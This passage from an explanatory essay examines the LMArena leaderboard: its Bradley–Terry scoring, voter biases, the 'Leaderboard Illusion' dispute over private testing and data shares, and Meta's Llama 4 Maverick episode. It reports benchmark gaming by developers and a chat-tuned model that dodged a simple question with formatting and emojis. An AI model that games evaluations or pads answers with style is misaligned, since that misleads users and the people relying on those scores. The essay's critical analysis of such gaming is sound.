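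A model's share of victories would be a misleading score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, with each language model in the place of an answer. On the scale customary for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)),

where s is a model's score. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%. Many places on the leaderboard therefore rest on differences that a visitor would hardly notice.

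The formula also lets Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would beat C. This may not hold if the models are good at different things, such as A at poetry and C at programming. The ranking also assumes that the recorded comparisons are a fair sample of how each model performs.

### Whether the votes agree with experts

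Visitors judge answers to their own questions, so they know better than anyone what they wanted, but they may not know whether an answer is true. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and concluded that visitors reward whatever looks competent. In one example, the winning answer misquoted a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Surge AI competes with free votes, so it has a commercial reason to disparage them. People also often disagree when two answers are close in quality, so a high rate of disagreement could come partly from difficult cases.

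Random mistakes and shared biases among visitors affect the rankings differently. If visitors sometimes choose at random, all the models' scores move closer together but their order stays roughly the same. If visitors share a bias, more votes only make the biased order more certain. Visitors seem to share some biases, since they favour long, heavily formatted answers and vote against refusals even when the request is harmful. Arena's style-control regression can correct for the preference for length and formatting, but no statistical correction can determine whether an answer is accurate.

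### The dispute over private testing

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns how it treats developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million contests between 243 models and found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and withdraw those that scored poorly. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from a university. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

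Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, because every score contains some random error and the highest tends to be one that the error raised. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. When they submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

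Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not meaningfully differ. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from random error. The more important question is how large this benefit is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes simulations in which testing 10 private versions adds about 100 points or testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this bonus disappears as new votes come in after release.

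Separating luck from real differences between versions makes the competing figures easier to understand. If the versions are equally good, the expected bonus from picking the best score depends on the random error in each score and the number of versions. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the typical error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 22 points too high. Arena's estimate of an 11-point bonus implies a typical error of about 5 points, roughly what 3,000 votes would give. Luck alone therefore gives a developer a modest advantage, which fresh votes remove, as Arena says.

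Private testing also gives developers an advantage that fresh votes do not remove. If the versions really differ in how much visitors like them, testing helps a developer find the most popular one, and its high score will last. Arena considers this a benefit because a benchmark should help developers identify their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on why visitors prefer that version, which may give better answers or may only use more headings and compliments.

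### Who gets the data

Arena's votes and prompts are also useful for training, and developers receive data from conversations with their own models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. Private versions also bring in more prompts. When the researchers increased the number of private versions from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

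Arena added to the difference by showing some models more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. When models disappear, the remaining contests may not connect all the models well enough to rank them reliably.

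Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on Arena Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little improvement on other tasks. This suggests that the models had learned to do well on Arena's kind of question rather than become more capable in general. Arena points out that Arena Hard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with real visitors.

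The two sides also counted open models differently. Arena said open models received 40.9% of the leaderboard's data and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The published paper lists models with downloadable weights, at 29.7%, separately from fully open-source ones, at 8.9%. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit models if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer to use them. Even if the rules are the same for everyone, a company with dozens of candidate models gains much more from unlimited testing than a university with one.

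### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of the new models, Maverick, went straight to second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had adapted the version on Arena for conversation, and it was not the version released to the public. Surge AI reports that when someone asked the Arena version for the time, it avoided the question with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

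The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added its public version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

RLHF is meant to adapt models to people's preferences, so Meta's aim was not unusual. The problem was that visitors voted on one model and developers then chose a different one based on the result. It is also unclear how much the model's style, its abilities and selection among 27 private versions each contributed to its high rank. As with GPT-4o, outsiders saw the combined effect of several decisions and could not test each one separately.

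### Arena after the criticism

In May 2025, LMArena revised its policy. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena would keep a public list of retired models from June, and from July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. New models would appear five times as often as ordinary ones until they had 3,000 votes, and the ten best models would appear three times as often as ordinary ones.

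Later rules go somewhat further. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested privately before release has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes, however many versions the developer tested. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, adds that the ranking code is public and that Arena has logged every method change since July 2025.

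These changes deal well with luck and improve transparency, but developers may still test many versions in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Without such rules, outsiders can't tell how many versions a developer tried before getting a high rank.

Arena has become a large business. LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 and said that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year. By June, its annualized revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Because Arena sells evaluations, it has a strong interest in being trusted, but it also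 has a reason to keep the biggest developers content.

Besides collecting votes on pairs of answers, Arena now measures factual accuracy, and in October 2026 it released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI can depart from human values in real use. Arena also runs a separate leaderboard for agents that carry out tasks with software tools, and revised that leaderboard's methods on 18 November 2026. One of the leaderboard's measures concerns commands that an agent runs on a computer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, an AI judge has decided since October which of these commands failed because of the agent's own mistake. It replaced simple rules because they had counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors.

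This shift makes sense because telling which of two agents made fewer mistakes over a long series of commands is harder for a visitor than comparing two poems, which takes only a glance. Arena's users still supply the tasks, but on measures like this one an AI model rates the agent's performance.
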